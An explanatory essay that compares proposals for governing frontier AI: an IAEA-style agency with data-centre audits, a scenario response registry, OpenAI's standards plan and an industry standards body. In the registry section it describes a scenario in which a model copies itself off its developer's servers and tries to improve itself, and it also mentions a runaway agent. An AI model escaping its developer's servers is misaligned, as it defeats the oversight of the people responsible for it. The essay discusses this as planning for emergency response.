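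Belfield's plan, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, would go much further. It starts with national regulators and ends with an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

Each country would gradually tighten its domestic requirements. At first, a developer would have to notify its government before a very large training run. Later, it would also have to submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for permission. It would have to protect the model's weights from theft and accept audits of its data centres. Finally, a regulator could block the release of a model that failed independent tests.

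These duties would apply above a threshold of computing power. Belfield takes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard and expects the figure to rise. Before training starts, a government can know how much computing power a developer plans to use, but it may not learn what the model can do until after training or even release. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, though, because a developer with a more efficient method could build a dangerous model below the threshold, and a harmless model could exceed it.

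The international agency would grow out of the existing institutes in five stages:

1. National institutes run their first frontier evaluations.
2. They develop the network between them.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether countries comply.
5. Inspectors try out audits of data centres.

The agency would also promote research and help members share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear medicine and power. Without this work, a country like Ghana, which has no frontier developer to inspect, would gain little from joining.

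Data centre audits could work without revealing trade secrets. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with a secret training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the work. Suppose a company declares that a large group of chips is idle while secretly using a tenth of them. If the auditor challenges 30 of these chips, the chance of picking at least one busy chip is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The method is less informative when most chips are busy with legitimate work, because the auditor must also check the company's usage reports.

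A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar countries from importing advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. This resembles Trager's plan to certify countries, but a chip ban is easier to enforce than a ban on goods made with AI, because customs officers can count chips.

The penalty would have the least effect on the countries that lead in AI. American companies design most of the advanced chips, and China is building its own industry in response to American export controls. The nuclear system has the same weakness. The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply mainly to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the United States and China choose which of their civilian plants to offer for inspection. An AI agency built on that model could inspect a chip importer in the Gulf thoroughly but have little power over a laboratory in California or Beijing.

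The last institution Belfield proposes might help with this. Allied governments and companies would train frontier models together in a secure US-led project, and later seek agreements with adversaries. But countries outside the alliance might then see the agency as a way to protect an American lead. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, which leaves open what governments should do in the meantime.

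### Filing plans before a crisis

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry", which is smaller and could start sooner. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies. In one, a model has copied itself off its developer's servers but tried and failed to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous the situation is. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

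The authority would compare the plans before anything went wrong. It might find that a developer expects the cloud company to cut off a runaway agent while the cloud company is waiting for a court order. The scenarios could be public, but the responses might be visible only to the authority and the organisations concerned, since an attacker could exploit them. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still take part, because they only have to say what they would do.

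The registry wouldn't test models, so a plan that begins "if the model can do X" would still depend on someone else to test whether it can. Companies with good plans could receive rewards such as lighter regulation, public computing time or government contracts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

That bond has to be large enough that a company would expect to lose more by ignoring the trigger than by shutting down. Suppose a promised shutdown would cost a company $100 million in sales, and the authority has a 50% chance of discovering that the company ignored the trigger. With a bond of $150 million, the expected penalty is $75 million, so ignoring the trigger is cheaper. The bond would have to exceed $200 million to change that. If better testing raised the chance of discovery to 90%, a bond of about $112 million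 would be enough.

Companies are likely to resist because, as Mengesha points out, vague commitments preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A registry that let them keep their triggers vague would settle very little, even if it collected many documents. Good triggers are also expensive to write and hard to set at the right level. If a trigger is too low, false alarms lead people to ignore the system, and if it is too high, harm builds up unnoticed.

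### Connecting what already exists

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report recommends linking existing efforts in five areas: safety evaluations, checks on whether developers keep their promises, incident response, rules for agents and open models, and help for countries with less expertise. The contributors, who include staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, don't speak for their organisations.

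The report also provides some evidence of how ready countries are, based on public information about 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most had set up institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Public documents can miss confidential arrangements, and the report warns against treating the results as a ranking. But if the findings are roughly right, a new global agency would have few competent national inspectors to rely on, so training them should come early.

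Responsibility would depend on what each organisation controls. The developer would answer for the model, and the hospital in Ghana for which staff can use it and what records it can open. For the most serious risks, the report recommends tests before deployment, thresholds fixed in advance, and ways to restore an earlier version or shut the system down. These are sensible precautions, but a recommendation gives no government the power to impose them on an unwilling developer.

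### OpenAI's proposed international standards

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, proposes that the United States lead an international effort to develop technical standards, including for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research needed to build their successors. The company says fully autonomous self-improvement is "not happening today" and shouldn't be attempted until it is safe.

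The standards would cover how to measure a model's capabilities, how far a company has automated its own research and how people supervise that work. They would also set common severity levels for incidents and thresholds for reporting them, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. That would fill a gap, since Australia and OpenAI had no agreed reporting threshold when the agent entered the Medicare portal. Measuring automated research would also be new, because the Network's guide covers finished models and not how companies develop them internally.

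Under OpenAI's plan, safety institutes would do the technical work and CAISI would coordinate it. OpenAI's list of suitable countries includes India, which isn't in the Network, but press accounts of the plan don't list China as a participant. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) reports that each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law. The standards wouldn't automatically create licences, compulsory pre-release reviews or approval requirements.

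This plan is a reasonable solution to the coordination game, because countries could agree on how to measure automation without agreeing on how much of it to allow. It does much less to reduce the temptation to test lightly, since a government could adopt the measures and never act on them.

OpenAI has separately asked for binding rules in the United States. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements that grow with a model's capability and for shared standards on when developers should slow down or stop. The September plan would be considerably stronger than it looks on its own if US law adopted such requirements and used the international measures to enforce them.

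The company had raised bolder ideas earlier in the year. In May, Lehane suggested a body resembling the IAEA that would include China, and said governments could build it by connecting CAISI with other countries' institutes. White House officials had already indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Around the start of July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a body that could act as a "governance mechanism over the labs", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He cited the IAEA, aviation rules and international financial standards as precedents.

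OpenAI argues that the United States is "well positioned to lead" because of its standing in AI and its influence over global finance, trade and defence networks. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* also quotes the company's warning that the alternative is a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system". American participation is necessary, but leadership through CAISI is harder to defend while the centre has little money, no permanent head and few published findings.

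OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia's job as turning international standards into open specifications that assessors can use. For instance, a standard might require "adequate" monitoring of agents, and a specification could list the logs an assessor should ask for. Such specifications would be useful to whichever coordinating body governments choose.

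### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own organisation. The idea came from Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who called in July for an American body to test the most powerful systems before release. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

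His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies then decided to go ahead without it.

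In September the authority was still only a plan. In its essay of 9 September, OpenAI said it wanted to work on industry standards with other laboratories, but it didn't announce an organisation. Two weeks later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the end of 2026 or early 2027 as the hoped-for launch date. The companies have confirmed only that they are working on a standards body.

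The fullest account of the plans is in Chinese. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would:

- support third-party tests before a model's release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises;
- certify auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted the authority to add to CAISI's work, but the group hadn't settled how the two would divide the testing.

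The same companies, with Microsoft, already have the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that identifies good practices, supports research and helps members share information. The new authority would mostly duplicate the Forum if it only published more good practices, but would go beyond it if it could certify auditors and judge whether a company had met a standard.

### For and against self-regulation

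Speed is the best argument for letting the industry start setting standards. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, and the White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The companies' engineers know the models, and the companies can grant access to them without waiting for a new legal power.

AI companies can also pay for the testing. Hassabis wrote that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because testing needs expensive computers and highly paid specialists. A 0.1% levy on a company's annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million, five times what Congress gives CAISI.

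Companies also have some reason to police one another, since an accident at one could bring harsh rules for all. American nuclear operators set up their own inspection institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It sends teams of experienced staff to examine each plant, and its ratings affect what operators pay for insurance. The institute is a serious precedent for self-regulation, but it has the backing of a federal regulator that can close a plant.

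The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The proposed AI authority would have no government oversight, and nobody has explained what it could do to a company that broke its rules. A developer that disliked a finding might leave. Calling the plan a "FINRA for AI" is therefore an overstatement, unless a law later gives the authority similar powers.

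Competitors worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but objects to a few companies choosing them. The authority isn't expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models at first, but once their models reached a certain capability, it could hold them to standards that their largest competitors had written.

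Some rules would be especially easy for companies to write in their own favor. For example, if the authority required developers to monitor everything a model does after release, a company that sells access through its own servers could comply, but one that publishes its model's weights could not. The rule might still be justified for a very dangerous model, but people would have more reason to believe that if the companies that profit from the rule hadn't drafted it alone.

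The possible appointments also raise a question about independence. The candidates for scientific adviser reportedly included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI, though some people on the list hadn't yet been approached. Both have expertise that few others have. But METR might want certification from the authority, and OpenAI would be subject to its rules, so Barnes and Christiano would at least have to stay out of decisions about those organisations.

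California is considering powers that the industry plan lacks. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are still proposals, and a state has limited influence abroad.

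The two approaches can be combined. The industry could write technical drafts and pay a fixed levy, while a government approves the standards and an independent board chooses the testers. Other countries would want seats on that board, since a country such as Ghana has no more say in a body run by three American companies than in one run by the US government.

### The proposals side by side

The table compares the six proposals. "Presumably" marks an inference from how a plan would work, or from the institution it copies.

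| Proposal | Who tests | Access | Who pays | Who decides | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation consortium (2023) | Accredited third-party evaluators | Presumably by agreement with member developers | Funders still to be found | A body with developers and evaluators as members | Members respond together |
| International AI Agency (posted 2025) | National institutes and independent evaluators; the agency checks national regimes | Legal power, including data centre audits | Presumably member states, as at the IAEA | National regulators for each model; presumably member states for the agency | A regulator can block release; a country can lose chip imports |
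| Scenario Response Registry (2026) | Nobody; organisations file response plans | The authority sees the plans | Presumably filers pay for their plans and bonds | A public authority, with an independent panel | The filer acts on its plan or loses its bond |
| World Internet Conference plan (2026) | Presumably existing institutes and testers | Depends on who controls the model | Presumably each participant | Governments and other participants, each for what it controls | Coordinated response, with shutdown as an option |
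| OpenAI's international standards (2026) | Safety institutes, with CAISI coordinating | Whatever national law or consent provides | Presumably governments | Each country | Whatever national law provides |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Third-party testers, possibly the authority too | Presumably by agreement with developers | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal | The founding companies for now; membership is undecided | No published penalty |

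Only the International AI Agency combines compulsory access with a penalty for a whole country, and it would take the longest to set up. The four other testing plans could begin with existing organisations, but they depend much more on goodwill. The registry could be added to any of them.

Britain wants G20 leaders to ratify its planned Manchester agreement on AI in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. That is too soon for an inspectorate like Belfield's, but it leaves enough time to agree on common incident levels and a standard test record, and perhaps on who should coordinate them.

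### One release under two designs

Suppose an American company finishes training a model in March and wants to sell it worldwide in May. With its filters off, the model breaks into a simulated hospital network in 30% of attempts, above the agreed limit of 20% for general release. These figures and some of the steps below are invented, because neither plan goes into this much detail.

Under the industry authority, the company hires a certified auditor, who works for three weeks with the access their contract allows and reports a 30% success rate. The company adds a filter, the auditor repeats the test, and the rate falls to 4%. The model now passes only if the limit applies with the filters on, and the authority's member companies wrote the rule that decides this. If the model passes, it goes on sale in May.

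If the company releases the model without fixing it, the authority could publicly criticize the company or expel it, but American law wouldn't stop the sale. A developer outside the authority could also publish the weights of a similar model in the same week. Ghana's health ministry would see a certificate for the first model but none for the second.

Under the International AI Agency, the company notifies an American regulator and submits a risk assessment before training begins. The regulator's testers later find the same 30%, and the regulator blocks the release until the company shows that users can't easily remove the new filter. The agency's inspectors check whether the regulator had full access, followed the agreed method and applied the limit, but they don't repeat the test. The second developer also needs permission if its model is above the computing threshold and its country belongs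 to the agency.

Suppose the White House wants the model on sale quickly and the regulator gives in. The agency could withdraw America's certificate, but losing chip imports would hardly hurt the country whose companies design the chips. If the developer were in a country that imports all its advanced chips, withdrawing that country's certificate could prevent the developer's next large training run. Ghana would at least learn from the agency that it could no longer trust the American approval, and its ministry could tell the hospital to wait.

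The agency could also do more damage than an industry auditor if the test was wrong. Perhaps the simulated network had an old flaw that real hospitals have repaired, and the true success rate is 10%. The auditor's mistake would delay the company by a few weeks and leave it with a filter it didn't need, but the agency's could keep a useful model from hospitals in every country for months, especially if the company had no quick way to appeal. The agency would therefore need a second team to repeat any test that blocks a release.
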